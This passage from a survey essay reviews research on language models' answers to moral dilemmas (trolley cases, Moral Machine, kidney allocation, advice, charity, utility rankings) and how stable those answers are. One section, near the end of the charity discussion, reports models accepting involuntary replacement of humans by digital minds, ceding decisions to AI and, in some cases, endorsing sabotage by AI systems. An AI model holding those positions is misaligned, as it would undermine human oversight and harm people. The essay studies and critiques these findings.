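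Developers want some convergence. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that post-training should make responses more accurate and less toxic, and that both changes reduce the range of likely outputs. This narrowing becomes harmful when people meet fewer points of view as a result. Someone who asks three chatbots about the Sleeping Beauty problem and gets 1/3 each time may reasonably conclude that the matter is settled, although philosophers still disagree.

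Researchers can easily separate reasoning from recall by changing a problem so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, as in the $1,001 version. They could also vary the predictor's accuracy from 50% to 100% and record where each model changes its choice. With the original $1 million prize, an evidential reasoner should switch to one box just above 50%, while a causal reasoner should never switch. A model that has only learned to associate "one box" with "Newcomb" should take one box even at 50%, where the predictor does no better than chance.

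## What models choose in moral dilemmas

Researchers have given models moral dilemmas that range from runaway trolleys to whether to leave a job.

### Trolleys, footbridges and the word "no"

In the standard trolley case, a bystander can save five people by pulling a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both acts kill one person and save five, but most people judge them differently. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 63% of philosophers would pull the switch and 13% would not, while 22% would push the man and 56% would not.

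A common explanation is that the footbridge plan uses the man as a means, since it is his body that stops the trolley. Diverting the trolley would save the five just as well if the side track were empty, so the death there is a side effect. Three simple moral views give three different pairs of answers:

| View | Pull the switch? | Push the man? |
|---|---|---|
| Only outcomes matter | Yes | Yes |
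| Killing someone as a means is wrong | Yes | No |
| Killing is always wrong | No | No |

A model might answer "no" to both questions because it holds the strictest view, because it prefers inaction, or because it tends to say "no" whatever the question.

Vanessa Cheung and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities in a 2025 PNAS paper. They first gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to 285 people in the United States. Where a moral rule conflicted with the greater good, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people, though models have no time or money of their own to lose.

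In a second study, with 474 people, the researchers varied the wording so that "no" sometimes meant inaction and sometimes meant action. The models still preferred inaction, but most of them, unlike the people, also leaned towards "no" whether it meant acting or not. A third study found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

To see how the two biases combine, suppose a model answers "no" 90% of the time to "Should I pull the switch?" and 60% of the time to "Should I leave the switch alone?"

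- It chooses inaction 90% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second, an average of 65%.
- It says "no" 90% and 60% of the time, an average of 75%.

The model's real preference for inaction is much weaker than the 90% a researcher would report from the first wording alone. Under the second wording, the model usually recommends pulling the switch.

A tendency towards inaction might be a value, because many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but a tendency to answer "no" is not. The models in these studies are now old, but anyone who tests a newer model with yes-or-no dilemmas still needs to use both wordings.

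### Self-driving cars and the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave similar choices to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters (the numerical weights in a network). Some configurations were different versions of one model, or the same model with extended reasoning on or off.

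Most models judged 10,000 scenarios, and those using extended reasoning judged 5,000. The scenarios varied nine factors:

- the characters' age, gender, social status and physical fitness
- whether they were humans or pets
- how many there were on each side
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

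For each factor, Takemoto estimated how much a change in that factor alone altered the chance that the model would spare a character. If a model spares young characters 70% of the time and elderly ones 30% of the time, with everything else balanced, the effect of age is 0.4. The nine effects form a profile of the model, and the original experiment supplies a profile for people. The distance between the two is

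D = √( Σ_i (m_i − h_i)² )

where m_i is the model's effect for factor i and h_i is the human one. "Alignment with human preferences" here means a small D.

Larger models were closer to people. The best-fitting curve was a power law, D ∝ S^(−0.10), where D is the distance from people and S is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would be about 21% closer (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79), and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.50), so two models of equal size could still differ considerably. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models were outside estimates because their developers don't publish them.

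The distance measure hides some important differences. In this invented example with only two factors, the first two models are equally far from people but would make quite different choices:

| Respondent | Effect of sparing more lives | Effect of youth | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model that ignores age | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Model that cares more about numbers | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
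| Model that answers at random | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

The random model is the furthest from people, which suggests that small models may be distant partly because they follow instructions poorly. Greater size may reduce the noise in their answers without changing any values. Takemoto guarded against poor instruction-following by preferring versions trained for conversation, but the smallest models also varied most from one to another, as they would if some were answering erratically. Extended reasoning brought models, especially small ones, closer to people, which fits the same explanation.

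A smaller distance from the human profile does not always make a model's choices morally better. Participants in the original experiment tended to spare people of high social status over people of low status. A model that ignored status would score as less aligned, though many ethicists would prefer it. The human profile is also an average over people who disagree, so a model could match it without matching any one person.

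After Takemoto accounted for size and model family, newer models' choices were no closer to people's than older models' were. This is only weak evidence that recent training methods have not moved models closer to popular opinion on these questions, because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

### Who should get the kidney

Choices about scarce medical resources are more realistic than trolley cases, and people have faced the same choices in earlier experiments. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on such choices in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a paper presented at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and all nine are now a generation or more old. In each scenario, two patients need the only available kidney.

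#### Three attributes

In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption or number of dependents. Nine of the 14 scenarios varied one attribute and the other five varied at least two. Each model completed the series 60 times.

Like most people, models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they disagreed with one another about dependents. When two 32-year-old non-drinkers differed only in having one dependent or two, GPT-4o always chose the patient with two, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with one 92% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people think about what a patient's death would do to the family, and that some models give such relationships less weight.

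GPT-4o's usual choices in all 14 scenarios fit a simple rule:

1. Choose the younger patient.
2. If they are the same age, choose the one with more dependents.
3. If that is also equal, choose the lighter drinker.

The usual choices of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 fit the same lexicographic rule, which compares people on one attribute and considers the next only if they tie. Consistent with this rule, GPT-4o always gave the kidney to a childless 18-year-old over a 32-year-old with two dependents. A person who weighed the attributes against each other might decide that a 14-year age difference matters less than having two children.

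#### Age against drinking

The second experiment used eight patient profiles, which combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). These make 28 pairs. The researchers compared 30 runs of each model with the choices of 289 people, and ranked the profiles by the share of pairings each one won.

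Every model agreed with people on the two best and two worst profiles. The differences were among the middle profiles, where a young heavy drinker competes with an old light drinker.

| Respondents | What decided the choice |
|---|---|
| People | Usually age, though drinking and poor health together could outweigh it |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Always age |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 | Always drinking |
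| The other two Gemini models | The same order of profiles as people |

GPT-4o also put drinking ahead of age here, contrary to the rule that fits its answers in the first experiment. The contrast in drinking was much larger this time, so a model that weighs the two attributes could reasonably change its answer. But the researchers had also kept earlier questions and answers in the prompt, to match how people take a survey. When they removed this history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku both put age first.

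Removing the history also changed Claude's preferred patient in 5 of the 14 original scenarios, all of which involved patients with different numbers of dependents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferred patient stayed the same in all 14. Claude's apparent preference for patients with fewer dependents is therefore poor evidence of a value. The shared preference for younger patients was much more stable under these changes.

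#### Contested cases

A third experiment separated easy cases from ones that had divided people in earlier research. When one patient was better on every attribute, models and people nearly always chose the same one. In the contested cases, most models often chose a different patient from the one most people chose. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how many hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and to obesity. Models also often chose against a patient who had committed serious crimes, regardless of any factor in that patient's favor, including having young children.

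The first difference looks consequentialist, because years of life and hours of work are outcomes. The treatment of crimes fits better with the idea that people can forfeit a claim to help, because a past crime has no effect on how much good the kidney will do.

#### Disagreement and indecision

Across the 14 scenarios, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority. For the eight models with a reported figure, the share ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dickerson and colleagues treat this as a failure to represent human disagreement. The comparison is reasonable for a system that advises many hospitals, but it doesn't show that the models are more decisive than any individual, who might also give the same answer every time.

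Letting respondents avoid the choice is a better test of indecision. When flipping a coin was an option, people chose it in many kinds of scenarios, but models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than any other model, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggests that people may choose the coin because "they don't want to accept agency" (quoted in Fetzer, 2026, *Who gets the kidney?*).

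However, someone may choose a coin flip out of a firm belief that both patients deserve the same chance, rather than indecision. Some philosophers, including John Taurek, have argued that a coin toss is the fair choice when each person has an equal claim to be saved.

The models here were more decisive, even about who gets a kidney, than those in the free-will polls, where six of nine voted "cannot say" on whether people have free will. This difference seems odd, but it may not hold generally, because the polls used newer models and a poorly framed question.

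The researchers also trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. The best of them, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 58% of people's choices before training and 77% after, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. After similar training with the coin included, the models did flip it, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

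### Advice on everyday dilemmas

More people ask chatbots about jobs, partners and friends than about allocating kidneys. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash on their set of dilemmas from Reddit. For all three models, Benevolence & Connection had the lowest winning rate of the four values. Exploration & Growth had the highest, though its lead over Achievement & Impact could be due to chance.

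Growth's winning rate was higher than connection's by 0.13 for GPT-4o, 0.16 for DeepSeek and 0.20 for Gemini. Its lead over Security & Stability was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.09. The separate forums show where these leads come from:

| Forum (dilemmas) | Growth's lead over connection: GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemini | Growth's lead over security: GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Women's advice (3,095) | 0.07, 0.09, 0.13 | 0.00, 0.01, −0.02 |
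| Careers (1,760) | 0.18, 0.21, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.15, 0.18 |
| Friendship (484) | 0.34, 0.35, 0.33 | 0.28, 0.21, 0.10 |
| Men's advice (389) | 0.16, 0.14, 0.19 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.06 |

Growth's lead over connection appears in every forum, and 11 of the 12 differences are statistically significant. Its lead over security comes mostly from dilemmas about careers. In the women's forum, which supplied more than half of the dilemmas, the models had no clear preference between growth and security, so they can't be said to favour growth over security in general.

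The lead over connection is largest in the friendship forum, but this may be due to the mix of dilemmas, since people there may often write about a friend who is treating them badly. In the men's, women's and friendship forums, the most common conflicts set security against respect, connection or commitment.

These results seem to conflict with those of Cheung and colleagues, who found that models preferred inaction, because growth often means moving, quitting or leaving. The format may explain some of the difference, since models that have to choose between "Option 1" and "Option 2" can't show a bias towards answering "no". The choice of dilemmas may also matter, because moving to a new city doesn't break a moral rule the way pushing a man off a bridge does.

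Hao and colleagues sorted their 10,000 Chinese-language dilemmas into Survival Security (such as health and safety), Social Order (such as equality and justice) and Civilizational Progress (such as benevolence and professionalism). Across eight models, Survival Security had the highest average score, at 61.5 out of 100, followed by Social Order at 60.4 and Civilizational Progress at 58.4. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on Social Order than on Survival Security.

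These scores measure thoroughness, not how much weight the models give each category. Hao and colleagues suggest that physical dangers are easier to write about fully because their consequences are clearer. The models' advice scored about 63 or 64 for justifying an action and for saying who was responsible, but only 52 or 53 for discussing whether the person could carry out the action. For example, the pesticide dealer who wants to stop selling toxic products would probably get better reasons for stopping than help with staying in business.

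### Where to give, what job to take and which future to want

Large questions about how to do good have been studied less carefully. In an informal test in May 2026, seven models were asked where they would donate if they had money to give away. They were three Claude models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 were tested at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of ten configurations.

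Eight of the ten models put global health first, usually naming charities with strong evidence of saving lives cheaply. Five based their answers on the principles of effective altruism, and two of those named the movement. Another two cited an organisation or method associated with it. Grok also proposed funding space exploration and scientific research, in line with its developer's stated mission.

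The second question was which jobs are morally best. When asked plainly, models tended to survey the possibilities without choosing. When told that people disagree and asked to use their best judgement, all ten drew on effective altruist ideas. Seven ranked work on catastrophic risks from AI first or second, counting ties. Seven listed "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary, but none ranked it above fourth.

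The test was small and exploratory. One person wrote the prompts, took one reply to each, and scored the replies. Account settings stayed active in private browsing and could have influenced some answers, but a repeat without them gave similar results. Repeated runs varied noticeably in how strongly they leaned towards effective altruism. The lean was weaker but still present when a charitable Catholic with no connection to the movement asked the free versions of three chatbots in her own words.

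The wording of the question may explain much of the pattern. Most people give to a cause they already care about, such as a local hospital or a church. Effective altruists are overrepresented among people who write online about where to give without a cause in mind, so a model that reproduces the usual answer will sound like one of them. When the prompt came from a parent who had just taken a son to hospital and wanted to help other families, Gemini's answers contained no effective altruist ideas in a couple of tries.

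Claude's answer to a question about religious giving is harder to explain in this way. Asked about *tzedakah*, the Jewish obligation to give, Claude recommended giving mostly to the community and to people close by, but also reserving a meaningful part for high-impact global charities, though the user had not asked about impact. One reply doesn't show how common this is, but questions that suggest a different tradition are a better test than questions that already sound like effective altruism.

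Models' stated principles about animals may not match their priorities. In David Freeborn's comparison, models favoured vegetarianism or veganism more than philosophers do. But in the May 2026 test, only three of ten answers about money and one of ten about jobs mentioned animal welfare. The two studies didn't test all the same models, and a person can refuse to eat animals while believing that malaria nets are a better use of money. Still, a model that considered factory farming a moral catastrophe would presumably mention it more often.

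In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models about larger-scale choices, such as how to run a leading AI company, how to divide philanthropic money, and whether digital minds should replace biological humans. Gundlach wrote some of the questions and adapted others. The evaluation, published on 15 November 2026, took about two weeks and was designed to cost less than $20 to run.

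The models gave similar answers to many of the questions:

- They were relatively comfortable with futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, in some cases even when the humans had not agreed to it.
- They generally accepted humans handing decisions over to AI systems if the gains in welfare were large enough.
- They preferred a world with several powers to one in which a single power dominates AI.
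- They generally rejected bargains with rogue AI systems.

The models differed on how large the welfare gains had to be. They disagreed more sharply about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and about how to enforce a pause in AI development. Some models endorsed sabotage by AI systems to prevent a perceived threat from AI.

Accepting an involuntary replacement of humanity would be an extreme position for an adviser, and it is hard to reconcile with a reluctance to push one man off a bridge. A model could reach it by counting only total welfare, whether that welfare belongs to humans or to digital minds. But the answers may depend heavily on how the prompts are written. If a scenario stipulates enormous welfare gains, a model can simply compare totals without addressing whether anyone could know that digital minds have welfare at all. A version that left the gains uncertain,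 or asked the model to recommend a first step, might get a much more cautious answer. Gundlach presents the results as preliminary and has yet to test how robust they are.

### What recurs and what varies

These studies use different models, formats and baselines, so they overlap less than a tally of their results would suggest. Some of the overlap comes from testing the same model, such as GPT-4o in both the kidney study and the Reddit study.

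Some leanings recur across at least two kinds of dilemma:

- Models favour measurable benefits. They give weight to years of life gained when allocating kidneys, to lives saved per dollar when choosing charities, and to welfare gains when judging futures. The preference for inaction in the studies by Cheung and colleagues is the main exception.
- Models settle on one answer where people divide. This is clearest in the kidney study, and it matches the narrow range of views in models' imitations of philosophers.
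- Personal ties tend to count for less than other goods. Connection comes last in all three models' advice on Reddit dilemmas, and the charity answers mostly favour strangers abroad. The kidney results are mixed, since several models did favour patients with dependents when nothing else differed.

Other leanings depend on the model, the dataset or the prompt:

- DeepSeek's models put a kidney patient's age first, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash put drinking first. GPT-4o switched between the two when the conversation history changed.
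- Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o disagreed about whether having more dependents helps a patient's case.
- Growth beats security in career advice but not in the women's forum.
- Effective altruist answers are common when a question names no cause and less common when it starts from a personal story.
- Models from different developers disagree about how much authority humans should keep over AI.

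## Whether the answers survive repetition, rewording and argument

In the kidney experiment, GPT-4o put drinking ahead of age, but it put age first when the researchers removed the earlier questions from the prompt. A preference that changes that easily may have no value behind it, from training or any other source. Researchers have tested other answers by repeating the question, rewording it, improving one of the options and arguing with the model.

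### Asking the same question again

The Stochastic Parrot's *I Asked 25 Models Their Ethics* (2026), another machine-run test judged by Claude Opus 5, covers 22 models despite its title. The models described their philosophical commitments and then answered twelve ethical questions with no hedging allowed. Eighteen refused to kill one person to save five. The other four, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Pro, GLM 5.3 and Muse Glimmer 30B, chose to kill. In follow-up checks, the near-unanimous answers did not depend on which letter stood for which option.

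Eight of the models then answered three contested questions four more times each. The questions were the kill-one dilemma, a question about equality of welfare, and a choice between family and strangers. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Glimmer 30B kept their original answers. GPT-6 Luna had refused to kill but chose to kill in all four retries, and it also reversed its welfare answer in all four. Gemini 3.8 Flash reversed its answers on killing and family in every retry, but never on welfare. Nemotron 3 Ultra repeated its original answer in two of the four retries on killing, two on welfare and one on family.

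Luna and Gemini were originally among the 18 models that refused to kill, but each chose to kill in four of its five answers. Using the more common answer for these two models would lower the number that refused to 16 of 22.

Chance is a poor explanation for so many complete reversals. If a model draws each answer independently and picks one option with probability p, the chance that its first answer differs from all four later ones is

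p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)p⁴

This probability is never more than 1 in 12, whatever the value of p, but Luna and Gemini each reversed their answers on two questions out of three. The publication may have chosen to retry these cases because the first answers looked odd, which would make reversals more common. Or the conditions may have changed. For example, the models may have been able to see their own self-descriptions only the first time.

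Four retries are also too few to show that an answer is firm. A model that gives the same answer 80% of the time will repeat its first answer in all four retries about a third of the time (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵). It will do this on all three questions only about 4% of the time, so the models that never changed an answer probably have stronger leanings than that.

There is less evidence of this kind about free will. In The Stochastic Parrot's free will test, three models gave the same account of their own determinism in every trial.

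### One ranking behind many choices

A model can repeat an answer without having a view that extends beyond that one question. Mazeika and colleagues made the broader claim that large models' choices fit together into a single ranking of possible states of the world. They fitted a random-utility model to each of 23 language models' choices among 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property.

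Part of Mazeika and colleagues' evidence comes from preference cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, so that no ranking fits all three choices. If a model chose at random within each pair, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns are. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that had been left out of the fitting, and did so more accurately for larger models. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

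When the survey was repeated on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with changes in presentation, each model's rankings stayed highly correlated across the versions. The changes included translating the survey into seven languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the question, replacing "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placing the question after long passages of software code.

The order of the options still mattered for some pairs. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as a sign of indifference in a forced choice. As evidence, they show that the utilities fit better when they average the two orders. But a constant bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern, since it would decide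 the choice only when the model had little preference. On either interpretation, GPT-4o values the car fairly consistently, and the order of the options matters only when the amount of money is close to that value.

A replication on newer models supports the basic finding. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and no model scored below 88.9% in any subject. Size did not appear to help, as the small Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.6% and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 93.4%.

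### Details of the survey

Doubts about such surveys are older than the utility research. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that small changes in phrasing could shift a model's answers by more than the differences in preference researchers were trying to measure. That same year, however, Jared Moore and colleagues found that the large models they tested were fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia.

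In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubted that models give stable answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. When they reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number, the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

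In a second experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating changed some preferences a lot, most of all the one between long-term and short-term thinking, but hardly changed preferences about hierarchy. This may not be an arbitrary change to the prompt, however, because a person may also reach a different view after thinking.

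#### The missing neutral answer

Khan and colleagues also challenged a result from the utility research. Mazeika and colleagues had used forced-choice questions to calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 11 countries on a four-point scale with no middle, and it again favoured some countries over others. They then added a fifth point, "No preference", and GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

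This result could mean that GPT-4o has no meaningful preference and breaks ties by nationality only when it has to choose. It could also mean that GPT-4o has learned to say that all lives are equal, and the forced choice shows a leaning it doesn't otherwise express. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated the second explanation, noting that a model may deny such a preference if someone asks directly.

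The size of the exchange rate is weak evidence for a strong preference. It comes from fitting a curve to the utility of saving N lives in a country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here a measures how much the number of lives matters and b is the country's starting level. If two countries have the same a and their starting levels differ by d, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a). If d is 1.15, the rate is about 2.7 to 1 when a is also 1.15, and about 10 to 1 when a is 0.5. A very uneven rate can therefore mean that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices.

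Asking about unequal numbers of lives would help to separate the two readings. Researchers could ask GPT-4o to choose between five American lives and one Japanese life, with "No preference" as an option. The model should save the one Japanese life if it values that life as much as ten American lives, but should save the five Americans if it uses nationality only to break ties.

#### Choices made during a task

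People rarely ask a chatbot outright to rank countries, and the model more often has to make such a choice while writing something. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries in five contexts: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video-blog script. The questions ranged from which country has "better vibes" to which has a higher life expectancy.

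The researchers compared every pair of contexts for every model and question, which made 300 comparisons. The difference was significant in 37% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The share was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for matters of fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the most, in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B the least, in 15. All five models leaned more than usual towards countries in the Global North when they were asked the bare question, and more than usual towards the Global South in the video script. A study that uses only bare questions may therefore record an extreme of a model's range and present it as typical.

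Trhlik and colleagues also repeated the utility survey with 50 outcomes. The broad order of the categories stayed the same in every context, but many rankings within a category changed. Exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If a is 0.5, a utility change of only 0.45 (0.5 × ln 2.47) produces that shift, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. The exchange rates are the most quoted numbers in this research, but they are also the most fragile because small changes in utility move them so much.

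These results are compatible with the earlier robustness checks. Software code is irrelevant to whether a model should prefer a car to $3,000, so the model can ignore it. A writing task is relevant because the model has to write for a particular audience. In the video script, it also has to speak as the user, so its answer is partly that of a persona. But an audience is a poor reason to change how many lives in one place are worth one life in another.

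A model may have several rankings and switch between them, which can make its choices look incoherent even if each ranking is coherent. If it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, so its majority choices form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the idea that models switch between rankings on choices about populations, half-lives, jokes and the characters in the Moral Machine, presenting each pair in four wordings and both orders.

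#### Familiar scenarios

Models may also give steadier or more human-like answers to scenarios that appear in their training text. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's less closely, though the size of the drop varied between models. The researchers argue that models are likely to differ from people on unfamiliar material.

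A model's answers can change too little under rewording as well as too much. If "he took the medicine to his neighbour" becomes "he took the medicine from his neighbour", the moral judgement should change. A model that rates both sentences the same is probably responding to a familiar story rather than to the changed word.

### Making one option better

Ajayi and colleagues tested coherence by improving or worsening one option and leaving the other unchanged. Suppose a model prefers A to B. If A⁺ is a better version of A, the model should also prefer A⁺ to B. If it chooses B over A⁺, its choices form a cycle, because it prefers A to B, A⁺ to A, and B to A⁺.

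They started with outcomes from the utility research and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a "ladder" of seven versions, with the original statement in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. The prompt gives a poor-quality generator and an excellent one as an example of changing quality rather than quantity. Human reviewers flagged ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 then checked whether each step was a real improvement. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

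Each version then competed against 30 fixed statements from other ladders or categories. For a coherent model, the share of wins against any one statement should never fall as the version improves:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produces 3,000 such series. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the percentage of series that never fall. Across 16 model configurations, it averaged 59.5%.

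| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When two versions from the same ladder competed directly, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Their choices failed to follow the ladder's order only when they compared each version with something else.

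The models' choices were far from random. Win rates generally rose with quality and stayed close to the best-fitting rising curve (an average R² of 0.93). In about 95% of ladders, a version's position also helped predict held-out choices. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models have a sense of direction but not a fully ordered set of preferences.

#### How strict the test is

A model can score 59.5% and still get most steps right, because each series has six steps and a single fall fails the whole series. If the steps were independent, a model that got 92% of them right would pass about 61% of the series (0.92⁶). By the same rough calculation, GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning got about 80% of steps right.

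The test is also lenient because equal win rates count as a pass, so a model that rejected every version of a statement would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, but its win rates stayed notably flat as the versions improved, and it had the lowest share of series with a significant trend (58% with reasoning on). Some of its apparent coherence may therefore come from not responding to the improvements. It also wrote the ladders, which could have made them easier for it to follow.

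#### Size and reasoning

Among the three GPT-5.4 models, the mid-sized one was the most coherent, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, scored 60.0%, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These results count against a simple rule that larger models have more coherent values. They don't refute the earlier trend, which was measured differently and included models with as few as half a billion parameters. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so a small model's coherence may come from a larger one.

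Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, and the smallest gained the most. But it barely helped Nemotron and lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score by about nine points, so the benefit may depend on how a developer trains a model to reason.

#### Why the two measures disagree

The results for GPT-5.4 Mini seem to support both sides of the dispute. A single ranking predicted 94.3% of its choices in the 2026 replication, but the model passed only 54% to 74% of the ladder series. Both results can be right, because a model that departs from its ranking in 6% of choices would complete six steps without a departure only about 69% of the time (0.94⁶).

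Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are usually far apart in value, so a little noise rarely changes their order. Neighbouring versions on a ladder are close together by design, so small changes in a model's response can easily reverse their order. A model that rarely produces cycles among random triples can therefore still produce frequent reversals on a ladder.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What stayed similar | What changed |
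|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Language, labels, typing errors, unrelated text | The ranking of outcomes | Choices between near-equals, with option order |
| Khan and colleagues | Answer scale, neutral option, request for reasons | Preferences about hierarchy | Many other cultural preferences; preferences between countries |
| Trhlik and colleagues | The writing task | The order of broad categories | Rankings within categories; exchange rates |
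| Ajayi and colleagues | The quality of one option | The general upward trend | The order of neighbouring versions |

### Contradictions between answers

A model can also contradict itself in the reasons it gives. In *Incoherent by Design*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for such contradictions in three small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They wrote four scenarios and framed each in terms of duties (deontology), consequences (utilitarianism) and character (virtue ethics). Each framing had three versions, which made 36 prompts and, with one reply per model, 108 replies.

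Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the replies into modal logic, a formal language for claims about what is necessary, possible, required or permitted. The researchers then compared each pair of replies within every set of three and counted the pairs that conflicted. Each cell below covers nine pairs, three from each model.

| Scenario | Duties | Consequences | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
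| Lying to a dying mother with dementia about her husband's death | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Dividing library funds between busy and small branches | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Funding care for dying children or a clinic that saves more lives | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissing a remorseful employee | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The study's headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from the first cell, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Over the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

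Even that may be too high, because the versions don't always concern the same act. In the dementia scenario, one prompt describes lying to the mother as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth. Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect her. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", so a model could answer "no" to one and "yes" to the other without contradicting itself.

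Some of the conflicts are also mild. Llama wrote in one reply that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against harm, with long-term effects in mind. Nokhiz and colleagues count these replies as failing to align because the first describes what the judgement rests on and the second states what a person ought to weigh, but most readers would see two versions of the same vague answer.

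The library example has a similar problem. Llama called it morally right to support smaller branches, then said that funding the busy ones could be justifiable "from a utilitarian perspective". The second remark may describe utilitarianism without endorsing it.

The study shows whether the principle behind an answer stays the same, which a forced choice would miss. A fairer version would ask about the same act in every prompt and repeat each prompt several times, because with one reply per prompt, a conflict could come from random sampling as easily as from the framing.

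### Reasons and pressure

A thoughtful person gives up a view when someone shows that it is wrong, so a change of position under argument is not always a defect. But it is hard to tell whether a model changed its answer because of the argument or because the user disagreed.

*Do language models have consistent moral views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a small test. The author put ten dilemmas to Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large 2512 and Qwen 2.5 72B, three times each, then presented a strong counterargument and asked again. The models reversed their position in only 11 of the 90 later answers. Llama did so five times, Qwen six times and Mistral never.

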